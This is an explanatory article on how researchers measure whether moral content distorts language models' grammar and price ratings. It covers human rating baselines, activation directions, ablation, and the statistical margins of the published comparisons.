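# Human baselines for measuring moral and non-moral value in language models

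## What it means to say a model gives moral value too much weight

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rate almost anything, including how virtuous an act is, how grammatical a sentence is, and how much a watch is worth. Researchers use these ratings to study what a model has learned about value and whether it distinguishes between different kinds of value. Some report that many models do not, and that the moral goodness of an act shifts a model's ratings of grammar or price more than it should.

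*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compares two scores from Qwen2.5 7B, an openly available Alibaba model that was asked to rate sentences for grammar from -10 (very ungrammatical) to +10 (perfectly grammatical). The model gave -3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult." It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement money on clean water for villages in drought.

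The low score looks like a mistake because the sentence about the children contains no grammatical error. The prompt told the model to give worse scores for more errors, so a sentence with none should score near the top. The water sentence, as Cho and colleagues quote it, has "retirement saving" where standard English has "savings", and their list of test sentences classifies that wording as having one error. The quotation may contain a slip, but if it doesn't, the model scored a sentence with an error 13 points higher than one without.

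A single odd score doesn't show that the model made a mistake and that morality caused it. We can check the sentence for errors in a grammar book and ask native speakers how it sounds to them. They gave a comparable sentence, "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients", an average grammar rating of 8.21. Neither check identifies the cause, since the model might give lower scores to gloomy words or unusual sentences whatever their moral content. A better test keeps the grammar and changes the deed, as in "I photographed my children at a rest stop because they were being funny." If that sentence scored 9, the difference in content would explain the gap, and if the same thing happened across many pairs, moral content would become the likely cause. Cho and colleagues took a similar approach, using 68 sentences that vary independently in moral content and number of errors. They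 call the conflation they found value entanglement.

### Kinds of value and human norms

A kind of value is a respect in which something can be good or bad, such as moral, grammatical or economic. The idea that these kinds differ in more than amount comes from philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in ethics and economics* (1993), which argued that people value things in different ways, not just more or less. For example, loving a child, respecting a colleague and using a kettle are three different ways of valuing.

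*Making Sense of Value* (Piper, 1996), a review of Anderson's book, explains the theory behind this. To value something for its own sake is to have a complex of favourable attitudes toward it, and each way of valuing has its own standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Parents who were proud of their children's achievements but indifferent when the children were in danger would fail the standards for love, however strong their pride. Cho and colleagues cite Anderson for the simpler idea that "good" means one thing when people apply it to a meal and something else when they apply it to a deed or a sentence.

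Philosophers disagree about whether values such as happiness, liberty and friendship all reduce to one "supervalue", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* puts it. The grammar test doesn't depend on the answer, because someone who thinks every moral good comes down to happiness can still count the errors in a sentence without considering who was hurt.

Pluralism does not imply that distinct kinds of value vary independently. A painting with a history of theft may sell for less, and a handbag may lose buyers after reports of child labour. In such cases the moral facts affect the price, so giving a low economic rating does not confuse moral value with economic value. Cho and colleagues therefore based their economic test on background objects with no moral role in the story, such as a nurse's watch. Grammar is a cleaner case because describing cruelty does not make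 a sentence ungrammatical.

According to the paper's abstract, moral value influences grammatical and economic ratings too much "relative to human norms". A human norm here is the average rating that a stated sample of people gives an item. The counterfeit-medication sentence has human norms of 8.21 for grammar and -8.14 for morality. The -8.14 means that the raters strongly disapproved of selling fake medicine. It is not a moral rule against selling it, and if the raters had approved, the positive average would also have been a human norm. Anderson uses "norm" in a third sense, for the shared social standards by which others can recognise an action as, say, honouring someone.

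A human baseline is the human result with which researchers compare a model's result. Here it is usually a relation between two sets of norms, namely how closely people's grammar ratings follow people's moral ratings across the same sentences. The people who supply the ratings are the reference population. Cho and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

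### Two ways of measuring, and one statistic

The direct way to measure how a model values something is to give it a sentence and a described scale, then ask for a number. People can answer almost the same question, so their ratings are easy to compare with the model's. Both sets of ratings depend on how the question is worded and which other items are shown.

The second method uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. While a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Cho and colleagues averaged the activations over 48 sentences about morally good deeds and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about bad deeds. The difference is an attribute vector, a direction in the space of possible activations along which items differ in one attribute, here moral goodness. A new sentence's position along that direction, called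 its projection, is a single number that serves the same purpose as a rating in the first method. Correct and incorrect sentences yield a vector for grammar in the same way, and names of expensive and cheap objects yield one for economic value. Researchers can also remove or reverse the part of the activations that lies along one direction and see whether the model's ratings change, a procedure called directional ablation. This method works only on models, so the human side of the comparison still consists of ratings.

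Both methods produce two columns of numbers for the same sentences. How the columns move together is usually summarized by the Pearson correlation, *r*, which runs from -1 (one column falls along an exact straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise along an exact straight line). Four invented sentences can show how it works.

| Sentence | Moral rating | Panel's grammar rating | Model's grammar rating |
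|---|---|---|---|
| I returned the lost wallet. | +8 | +9 | +9 |
| I returning lost wallet. | +8 | -5 | -5 |
| I kept the lost wallet. | -8 | +9 | +1 |
| I keeping lost wallet. | -8 | -5 | -9 |

The calculation takes each rating's distance from the average of its column, multiplies the two distances for each sentence, adds up the products and divides by a term that removes the units:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

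Here *x* is the moral rating and *y* is the grammar rating. The panel's grammar ratings average 2, so the products are 56, -56, -56 and 56. They sum to zero, so *r* = 0, and knowing whether the narrator returned or kept the wallet doesn't help predict the panel's grammar rating. The model's grammar ratings average -1, so the products are 80, -32, -16 and 64. Their sum, 96, divided by about 217 gives *r* = 0.44. The invented model gives lower grammar ratings to the ungrammatical sentences, but it also lowers its ratings for both sentences about keeping the wallet. The real correlations are similar, at 0.05 for Cho and colleagues' human raters and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B.

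The correlation *r* cannot show that a model is merely strict, because it would stay the same if the model scored every sentence three points lower. The value of 0.44 also doesn't show which rating influenced the other. Comparing the rows of the table does: the moral ratings stay the same whether the grammar is good or bad, so the influence must run from morality to grammar. The same penalty for immoral content gives a smaller *r* in a set of sentences where the grammar varies more. And if a model marked down very good and very bad deeds equally, *r* could be zero even though moral content was affecting the scores.

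### What "too much" needs

Over-influence is the finding that one kind of value affects a model's rating of another kind more than it does in a chosen reference. Without the reference, 0.46 is just a number. There are at least five candidates:

- No influence at all. The grammar rating should stay the same whatever the narrator did, and in a balanced set of sentences the correlation should be zero.
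- An external criterion, meaning a standard that does not come from raters. A count of grammatical errors is one, and the retail price of a watch is another.
- The ratings of a human panel. Whatever influence moral content has on the panel's grammar ratings, the model may show as much before anyone calls it excessive.
- The ratings of another population, for instance speakers of another language. Psychologists have mostly studied people from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), whose answers may not be typical. The comparison also requires measurement equivalence, which means that the question and its scale measure the same thing in both groups.
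- The model's own rating of the item without the moral context. A researcher asks for the value of a Casio F-91W by itself, then for its value in a sentence about a kidney donation, and takes the difference.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a panel's grammar and moral ratings correlated at 0.20, a model with the same correlation would show no excess moral influence relative to the panel, but would show some relative to the standard of no influence. Distance from an external criterion, such as a count of grammatical errors, does not identify the cause of a model's errors. A model that overlooked missing articles, for example, would disagree with the count for reasons unrelated to morality.

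Cho and colleagues used different references for grammar and economic value. Their 2025 workshop version, also called *Value Entanglement*, made the claim only for grammar and used human ratings for comparison. When they later added economic value, they treated retail prices as the correct values and did not ask people to rate what the objects were worth. The later abstract applies the phrase "relative to human norms" to both, but it is literally accurate only for grammar.

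### Differing from people and being wrong

Saying that a model's ratings differ from people's is not the same as saying that the model answers the question wrongly. The first claim requires asking human raters and the model the same question, while the second requires a right answer. Cho and colleagues conflate the two when they warn that models unable to distinguish kinds of good will value things in a way that is distorted relative to human norms, and that this could lead to errors in judgment. Such errors may well follow, but a difference from human norms does not by itself establish them.

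For the sentence about the abandoned children, the model probably both differs from people and is wrong. The sentence has no errors and speakers gave a similar one a high score, so a score of -3.77 fits neither fact. With watch prices, it is easier for only one of these claims to be true. The study lists the Omega Speedmaster Moonwatch at $7,500. If a panel of people who know little about watches estimated its price at $1,500 on average, a model that answered $7,500 would differ from them and be right. The opposite can happen with grammar. If people marked down well-formed sentences about cruelty, a model that did the same would match the human norm and still be wrong by the count of errors.

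Sometimes a question is too vague to show that a single rating is wrong. The economic scale in the study runs from -10, for a value near $0, to +10, for $1,000,000 or more. If every step on it stands for the same number of dollars, the $7,500 Omega watch belongs at about -9.9. If the scale starts at $1 and each step multiplies the value by the same amount, the watch belongs at about +2.9. The prompt does not say which spacing to use, so either score is defensible. But the $25 Casio should not score above the Omega on any reading of the scale.

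Moral ratings cannot be checked against anything like a price list. If a model rated the sale of counterfeit cancer medicine -3, where the panel's average was -8.14, most readers would want to call the model wrong, not just different from the panel. They would need a moral argument for that, because the average only shows what the raters thought. Anderson similarly distinguishes valuing something from its being valuable. On her account, a thing is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it. Piper points out that Anderson uses "makes sense" in two ways. Sometimes it means that others can understand why a person has an attitude, whether or not they share it, and sometimes it means that the person ought to have it. A panel's ratings can help show whether others understand an attitude, but they do not show whether anyone ought to have it, however many raters a researcher adds.

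## Measurements inside the models

Qwen2.5 7B gives low grammar scores to some well-formed sentences about bad deeds, but the scores don't show where in the model the judgments of grammar and morality combine. The model might compute the two separately and combine them only when it produces a rating, or they might already overlap in its activations before anyone asks for one. Cho and colleagues measured that overlap, then altered the activations to see whether the ratings changed.

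### Finding, reading and removing a direction

Each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Cho and colleagues used the list for the last token of each sentence, since by that point the model has processed everything before it. At a given layer, the attribute vector for moral goodness is

$$d=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t\in D_+}x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t\in D_-}x(t),\qquad \hat d=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

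Here *x(t)* is the activation for sentence *t*, and the two sets *D* contain the sentences about good deeds and bad deeds. Dividing *d* by its own length gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The projection of a new sentence is

$$p(t)=\hat d\cdot x(t)$$

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Directional ablation subtracts some multiple of that projection from the activation:

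$$x'=x-\alpha\,(\hat d\cdot x)\,\hat d$$

With α = 1, every sentence's projection onto the direction becomes 0. With α = 2, which the paper calls double ablation, a projection of 2 becomes -2. In both cases, the components at right angles to the direction don't change.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per sentence instead of thousands. If sentences about good deeds average (2, 2) and sentences about bad deeds average (-1, -2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the moral direction, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the grammar direction is (1, 0), so a sentence's grammar projection is its first number. Now take two sentences without errors.

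| | Good deed | Bad deed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (-1, -3) |
| Moral projection | 2 | -3 |
| Grammar projection | 2 | -1 |
| Grammar projection after removing the moral direction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grammar projection after reversing the moral direction | -0.4 | 2.6 |

Both sentences are equally grammatical, but their grammar projections differ by 3 because the moral and grammar directions overlap. Removing the moral direction makes the grammar projections equal. Reversing it makes the sentence about the bad deed look more grammatical than the other. If the directions were at right angles, neither operation would affect the grammar projections.

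Researchers usually measure the overlap between two directions by their cosine, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. In the example it is 0.6. Cho and colleagues mostly report instead the correlation between projections onto the two directions across a set of sentences, which depends on the sentences as well as the directions. Their test set pairs every deed with every level of grammatical error, so if each direction tracked only its own attribute, the correlation should be close to zero.

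### Moral content in the grammar direction

In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and grammar projections peaked at 0.75 in layer 21 of 28. At that layer, both the number of errors in a sentence and the deed it described affected its grammar projection, but the number of errors had no reliable effect on its moral projection.

At layer 21, the direction built to detect bad grammar responded more to the moral level of the narrator's deed than to the number of grammatical errors, but how much more is less certain. Cho and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the projections among its possible sources. The appendix to a later version of the preprint contains two such analyses for this layer, with different results. In one, the moral level of the deed accounts for about three times as much variation in the grammar projection as the number of errors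 does. In the other, it accounts for about 1.4 times as much.

The discrepancy is more serious for the other two models that the first preprint examined internally. In one analysis, errors strongly affect the grammar projection at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2 9B (F = 46.05, where F compares the differences between levels with the scatter within them), but in the other they have no detectable effect (F = 0.68). The analyses disagree in the same way at layer 17 of Mistral Small 24B. If the second set of figures is right, the "grammar" direction in those layers hardly detects grammar, and its correlation with the moral direction is weak evidence of whether the model confuses grammar with morality.

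The appendix also lists "I goes to the store everyday" among the positive examples for grammar and the correct version among the negative ones. This is most likely a labelling mistake, since the main text of the first preprint gives the pair in the expected order. If the code had used the appendix's order, the grammar vector would point towards errors and the sign of every correlation with it would flip. The ablation results would not change, because the formula uses the vector twice, so reversing its direction has no effect.

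The paper says that subtracting the averages isolates an attribute by holding everything else constant. That is nearly true for "I go" and "I goes", but not for the sentences that define the moral direction. The good deeds include hiding a child from soldiers and carrying strangers out of a burning building, while the bad deeds include releasing a swarm of nanobots and faking a video in which a world leader declares war. The two groups differ in technology, scale and plausibility as well as morality. They probably also differ in how pleasant they are to read about, so the vector may partly measure pleasantness. The main control task, rating the sizes of animals, can't rule this out because animal size has little emotional charge.

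Cho and colleagues also tested embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, as a stand-in for the internals of commercial chatbots, which outsiders can't inspect. Here they built the directions from adjectives, such as "ethical" minus "unethical" and "well written" minus "poorly written". In OpenAI's embedding model, the moral and grammatical projections of the test sentences correlated at 0.80. But the grammar projections correlated at only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings, and at 0.68 with their moral ratings. In Google's embedding model, the grammar projections correlated at -0.09 with people's grammar ratings. The grammar direction may therefore just be a direction for praise, which the adjectives on both lists have in common. These figures only weakly support the paper's suggestion that the chatbots' underlying representations may still carry the conflation even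 where their ratings don't show it.

### The price direction changes sign

Cho and colleagues built a direction for economic value from pairs such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. In early layers, the projections of their sentences onto the moral and economic directions were positively correlated, at 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral Small 24B. In middle layers, the correlation turned negative in all three models. It reached -0.80 at layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, where sentences about good deeds lay towards the cheap end of the economic direction.

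This is hard to reconcile with the model's answers. When Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects in these sentences, it gave higher values to those that appeared beside good deeds, and its economic and moral ratings had a correlation of 0.73. If the ratings came directly from the price direction at layer 17, the correlation would be negative. The paper calls the change of sign an inversion and doesn't test what causes it.

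The economic direction may not represent price in these sentences. At layer 9, where the correlation is positive, the moral level of the deed accounts for about twenty times as much variation in the economic projection as the object's price tier, and the effect of the price tier is not statistically reliable. The layout of the sentences may contribute. In one sentence that Cho and colleagues used, the narrator sees an Omega watch on a nurse while donating a kidney. The watch appears early, and the last token is part of the deed's description. The direction came from object names alone.

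In Alibaba's newer Qwen3 14B, neither the deed nor the price tier reliably affected the economic projection at the layer chosen for analysis. Yet the model's economic ratings correlated with its moral ratings at 0.76, slightly more than in Qwen2.5 7B. The projection therefore did not capture whatever produced the conflation in the ratings.

### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether a direction affects the answers, which correlations between projections can't show, Cho and colleagues altered the activations at every token, one layer at a time, while the model was producing ratings. They relied mainly on reversal, which they found more consistent and selective than removal. They counted a change as significant only if the result differed from the unaltered model's and the change was larger than on a control task.

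The moral direction passed this test. On a separate collection of moral scenarios, altering it in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, which is still fairly high. If the ratings depended on this direction alone, removing it would bring the correlation to about zero, and reversing it would make the correlation negative. The model must have other sources of moral information, or later layers must restore some of what the intervention removes.

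The same intervention also moved the model's grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between its economic ratings and the objects' retail prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This is the best evidence in the study that moral content was interfering with the model's judgment of price, because the intervention altered only the moral direction. The wording of the price scale stayed the same, so wording alone is a less likely explanation.

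The improvement is partial, since the correlation with price was 0.78 when the model rated the objects without a story. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in the ratings associated with price, which is 4% in the unaltered model, 30% at the best layer and 61% without a story. The 0.55 is also the highest value among many layers, and picking the highest tends to overstate the effect.

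In the two-number example, reversing the moral direction turned the moral bias around instead of removing it. If Qwen2.5 7B worked the same way, the reversal should have led it to overvalue objects beside bad deeds. Its price ratings improved instead, which suggests that the reversal cancelled only part of the moral signal. That would fit the fall from 0.92 to 0.68. The abstract's word for the outcome, "repaired", is too strong, because the change also makes the model worse at rating morality.

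The other two directions gave less clear results. Altering the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected, but in some layers it also brought moral ratings closer to people's. This is surprising because the number of errors had almost no effect on moral ratings before the change. Altering the economic direction had no consistent effect on economic ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the low starting correlation of 0.20, which had little room to fall. They may be right, but there is still no evidence that the model uses the economic direction to judge price, and the -0.80 at layer 17 depends on that direction.

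### Models before and after instruction tuning

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Cho and colleagues suspected that both stages could produce entanglement. People use "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases alike in ordinary language, and those who choose the better of two answers during the later training rarely say in what respect it is better.

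Base models are poor at using rating scales, so the comparison uses only projections. In the base versions of all three models, moral projections correlated with both grammatical and economic projections. This supports the claim that learning to predict text is enough to produce overlapping directions.

The versions of the paper differ on whether instruction tuning strengthens the overlap. The first preprint, from February 2026, reports stronger effects after tuning and concludes that both stages of training contribute. The discussion in the later version describes base and tuned models as equally entangled. Neither statement fits all three models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the base and tuned models were statistically indistinguishable in the middle layers, with differences in correlation of 0.09 for grammar and 0.05 for price. In Gemma-2 9B, the differences were 0.15 and 0.58, both significant.

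In Mistral Small 24B, the differences between the two versions' correlations were 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. Two correlations with the same sign can't differ by more than 1, so at those layers one version's correlation must be positive and the other's negative. "Equal" is clearly wrong for that model, and "stronger" doesn't describe a change of sign very well either. The data support the narrower claim that the overlap exists before instruction tuning and that how it changes afterward varies between models.

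### One axis for approval and agreement

The overlap might not be specific to morality. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) argues that models represent many kinds of evaluation along a single direction, including judgments of what is good and what is true. The paper calls this direction the valence-assent axis.

They found it without sorting examples into good and bad. They gave Qwen2.5-14B, a larger relative of the model discussed above, statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed them. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

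Lu and colleagues compared this axis with two others. One came from asking the model whether words like "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, and the other from asking whether claims about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", were right or wrong. Projections onto the original axis correlated at 0.964 with projections onto the word axis and at 0.995 with projections onto the alphabet axis. A high correlation is less surprising for the alphabet claims, because each one is either true or false, and any two directions that separate them into the same tight clusters will give a correlation close to 1. Lu and colleagues also say that the original axis is not identical to the ones derived from individual tasks.

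The interventions are more informative. Lu and colleagues added multiples of a direction to the activations instead of removing it. This shifted the model's judgments of whether news headlines were positive or negative and its choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no reliable effect on choices between words like "apple" and "banana". Pushing the model towards a false answer also changed its stated reasoning. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Steering along the corresponding axis shifted value judgments and headline ratings in all eight models tested.

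A shared axis of this kind could explain the grammar results. Calling a sentence correct is a favourable judgement, so approval of a deed might make a model more likely to call the sentence describing it correct. However, Lu and colleagues didn't test grammar or price, and one finding counts against this explanation. An axis of general approval should make good deeds look more valuable in every layer, but in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B the moral and economic projections were strongly negatively correlated. The explanation would need an extra assumption, such as that the model treats a very high price as something bad.

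The axis might also mainly represent agreement. All the tasks that define it require a verdict, and the measurements come from just before the model gives one. In smaller models, the axis followed the model's answers more closely than the correct answers, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that it reflects internal confidence. They predict that it will have little effect when no verdict is needed, as in adding 3 and 8. A direction for agreement would not show that a model has confused goodness with truth, just as nodding at both a kind act and a correct sum doesn't show that a person has confused them.

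### When overlap matches people

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings of words on different scales are strongly correlated. For example, people who call something soft tend to call it kind as well. In a method called the semantic differential, respondents rate words on scales such as warm-cold, soft-hard and ugly-beautiful. Ratings on dozens of scales reduce to three dimensions with little loss of information: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers have found these dimensions in many countries.

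Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, asked whether language models have the same structure. Their human data came from a survey in which 1,750 Americans, recruited through Prolific to resemble the US population, rated 360 words. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. They analyzed 301 of the words and 28 of the 40 scales.

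Kozlowski and colleagues used each model's embedding matrix, a table that stores one fixed list of numbers for each token. Unlike activations, these numbers don't depend on the surrounding text. For each scale, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's list from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. The resulting direction plays the same role as an attribute vector, and each of the 301 words has a projection on it.

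Across the scales, these projections correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7 in Google's Gemma 3 models. More importantly, the scales overlapped in much the same way as in people's ratings. Three dimensions accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variation in the projections, and they resembled the three that psychologists had found in people. The overlap between scales gives a much richer human baseline than a single correlation, since 28 scales form 378 pairs to compare.

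The overlap affects the models' answers too. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the word "winter" towards *beautiful*, the model became more likely to associate winter with *kind* than with *cruel*. These side effects were larger when the two directions were closer together. They also tried whitening, a mathematical transformation that removes the correlations between directions. Whitening had reduced such side effects in earlier work, but here it lowered the average match with people's ratings by about 20%.

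Cho and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that suppressing the moral direction brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. The overlap between directions therefore counts as a defect in their study, but as a human trait in the other paper, although both studies used raters recruited through the same website.

The disagreement comes largely from the raters' different tasks. Someone who links winter with cruelty is reporting an association, and no fact about winter makes that answer wrong. Someone who rates grammar is told to consider the number of errors, so associations are a distraction. The same person could find the sentence about counterfeit cancer medicine repellent, associate it with ugliness and cold, and still give it full marks for grammar, so a grammar survey would miss the overlap that a survey of associations would pick up.

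The choice of items also affects how ratings correlate. The 68 grammar sentences balance good and bad deeds against good and bad grammar, but the 301 words aren't balanced this way. If most kind things in the list are also soft, ratings of kindness and softness will correlate even among people who distinguish the two perfectly. The survey therefore can't separate confusion between qualities, in people or in models, from a tendency of those qualities to occur together.

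Some models also show overlap in their activations but very little in their answers. In Qwen3 32B, the deed reliably affected the grammar projection at the layer chosen for analysis. But the model's grammar ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's grammar ratings and at only 0.04 with their moral ratings. Overlap in the activations is therefore not enough to show over-influence in a model's judgments. It may be a risk, or a leftover of learning from human language that a capable model can ignore when the question requires it.

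### What brain research could add

The panel's correlation of 0.05 between moral and grammatical ratings is a baseline for the model's own ratings, which correlated at 0.46, but not for the 0.75 found in layer 21. The 0.75 was measured at a stage of processing before any answer, and the panel's ratings contain nothing comparable. A person's moral and grammatical reactions might overlap just as much at some early stage and separate before the person moves the survey slider.

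The nearest human counterpart to an activation is a measurement of brain activity. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain converts different rewards into a common neural code so that it can compare them, an idea known as common currency theory. Lu and colleagues describe their axis as functionally similar to such a code. Another dimension seemed to track how strongly the model judged, and they compare it to confidence signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

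If the theory is right, people also have a shared scale for different goods and can still tell a kind act from a good bargain, so a shared scale is not by itself a sign of a fault. But the theory is about choices between rewards, such as money and a meal. Checking a sentence for errors isn't a choice of that kind, and it need not involve the common code used to compare rewards.

A real baseline would require scanning people while they read the 68 sentences. Researchers could then look for one pattern of brain activity that separates good deeds from bad and another that separates correct sentences from incorrect ones, and correlate the two sets of projections. Brain scanners average over very large numbers of cells and pick up noise, which tends to lower correlations, while a model's activations can be read exactly. Researchers would have to correct for that difference before comparing the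 result with 0.75. They would also have to decide which brain region corresponds to which layer, and the choice matters because the correlation within one model ranges from 0.37 to -0.80 depending on the layer.

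## How much one panel of human raters can show

The claim that moral content influences models' grammar ratings too much rests on one human result, the correlation of 0.05 that Cho and colleagues found between people's moral and grammar ratings. Other raters or other sentences would have given a somewhat different number. The difference may not matter for a model with a correlation of 0.46, but it could change the conclusion about a model with a correlation of 0.33 or 0.17.

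### From individual answers to one correlation

Cho and colleagues recruited two groups of 67 people, one to rate morality and the other to rate grammar. Each person rated a random half of the 68 sentences, one at a time, with a slider. The researchers dropped anyone who failed any of three attention checks, averaged the remaining ratings of each sentence, and correlated the grammar averages with the moral averages.

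The reported numbers don't add up. If 67 people each rate half the sentences, each sentence gets about 34 ratings, but the paper reports 41. Getting 41 would take 82 people, or people who rated more than half the sentences. Exclusions can't explain the difference, because they lower the count, and the appendix doesn't resolve it either. The effect on precision is small, since 41 ratings give an average with a standard error only about a tenth smaller than 34 do. (The standard error is roughly how far the average would move if a new group of the same size did the rating.)

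The paper also doesn't report how many people failed the attention checks. That number would help readers judge the baseline, because strict checks select careful raters, who may be better than most people at ignoring the deed when they rate the grammar.

Even some raters who passed gave odd answers. The sentence "I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patients" has an average moral rating of -8.38, with a standard error of 0.71. With 41 raters, that implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is impossible if everyone answered zero or below. At least one person must have rated selling fake cancer medicine as virtuous, more likely through a slip of the slider or a misreading than from a sincere moral view.

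A few such answers hardly affect the averages as a whole. Reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that does not come from noise among raters. For the six example sentences in the paper, the reliability of the grammar averages is about 0.99, because the averages run from -7.45 to 8.88 and their standard errors are at most 0.70.

But that figure is high mainly because the sentences vary widely in how many errors they contain. Moral influence would appear in the much smaller differences between equally correct sentences. For example, the correct sentence about donating a kidney averaged 8.88 for grammar, and the correct one about fake medicine averaged 8.21. The 0.67-point gap has a standard error of about 0.7, so we can't tell from this pair alone whether the deed affected people's grammar ratings. Detecting a small effect with this panel requires many such pairs.

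### The margin around 0.05

To find the margin of error of a correlation, statisticians usually apply Fisher's transformation, which puts it on a scale where its standard error depends only on the number of items:

$$z=\operatorname{atanh}(r)=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 68 sentences, the standard error is 0.124. A correlation of 0.05 barely changes under the transformation, so the 95% interval on the transformed scale is 0.05 plus or minus 0.243. Converting back gives a range from about -0.19 to 0.29.

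The interval is wide when converted to rating points. If the moral and grammar averages have about the same spread, a correlation of 0.05 means that the average grammar rating rises by 0.05 points for each moral point, or 0.8 points between a deed rated -8 and one rated +8. At the top of the interval, that difference would be about 4.6 points, a large moral influence on people's grammar ratings. At the bottom, people would rate the grammar of sentences about bad deeds about 3 points higher. Cho and colleagues call the human ratings "uncorrelated", but the interval alone doesn't rule out a moderate correlation.

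### Comparing the panel with a model

A model's correlation has a margin of error too, so checking whether it falls outside the human interval isn't enough. The usual tests divide the difference between the two correlations by its standard error:

$$Z=\frac{(\operatorname{atanh} r_{\text{model}}-\operatorname{atanh} r_{\text{panel}})\sqrt{n-3}}{\sqrt{2-2c}}$$

A *Z* above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The term *c* measures how strongly the two correlations vary together by chance. If the model and the people had rated different sentences, *c* would be 0, and a model would need a correlation of about 0.37 to differ significantly from 0.05, so Gemma-2 9B's correlation of 0.33 would not be significantly different.

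But they rated the same sentences. If the good deeds in the set happened to have clearer wording than the bad ones, both correlations would rise, but much of the effect would cancel out in the difference between them. Steiger's *z*-test accounts for this by estimating *c* from the correlations between the model's ratings and people's. For Gemma-2 9B, *c* is about 0.39, which makes the test more sensitive.

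Cho and colleagues report *p*-values for these comparisons without naming the test. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true correlations were equal.) They name Steiger's test only where they compare base models with instruction-tuned ones. Both tests can be recalculated from the rounded correlations in the first preprint:

| Model | Correlation | *p*, treating the sentences as different | *p*, Steiger's test | *p*, as reported |
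|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.011 | <0.001 | <0.01 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.06 | not significant |

Neither test gives the reported *p*-value for Gemma-2 9B, and rounding cannot explain the gap. A *p*-value of 0.03 is also weak evidence because the first preprint compares seven models with the panel. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so *p* would have to be below about 0.007. On Steiger's test, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B easily meet that threshold, but Gemma-2 9B does not.

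Mistral Small 24B's ratings follow people's closely, so *c* is high and the test can detect a small difference. Its non-significant result is borderline, because rounding in the published correlations could put the *p*-value on either side of 0.05. The data therefore don't establish that this model keeps morality and grammar apart as well as people do.

### Seventeen deeds in four versions

Both tests treat the 68 sentences as separate pieces of evidence, but the sentences describe only 17 deeds (seven good, three neutral and seven bad), each written in four versions with different levels of error. The number of errors hardly changes the moral rating. For example, three versions of the kidney sentence averaged 9.05, 9.53 and 8.66 for morality. The moral ratings therefore amount to about 17 different values, each repeated four times.

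With only 17 independent sentences, the interval around 0.05 would run from -0.44 to 0.52. That is probably too pessimistic for the human panel, because every deed appears with the same range of errors. If a deed's moral rating is the same in all four versions, the correlation across the 68 sentences is

$$r=r_{\text{deeds}}\times\frac{s_{\text{deeds}}}{s_{\text{all}}}$$

Here *r*<sub>deeds</sub> is the correlation between the 17 moral ratings and the deeds' average grammar ratings, *s*<sub>deeds</sub> is the standard deviation of those 17 averages, and *s*<sub>all</sub> is the standard deviation of all 68 grammar ratings. If *s*<sub>deeds</sub> is 1 point and *s*<sub>all</sub> is 7 points, *r* must be between -0.14 and 0.14, whatever the deeds are. If people mostly count errors, *r* will be close to zero with almost any selection of deeds, and the true margin around 0.05 may be narrower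 than the standard formula gives.

The small number of deeds is a bigger problem for an entangled model. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.46 requires the deeds' grammar averages to have a standard deviation at least 46% as large as that of the full set. Only 17 deeds are available to show that morality causes this variation, and the good and bad ones differ in other ways. For example, two of the seven bad deeds involve medication, and a model might react to that topic instead of to morality.

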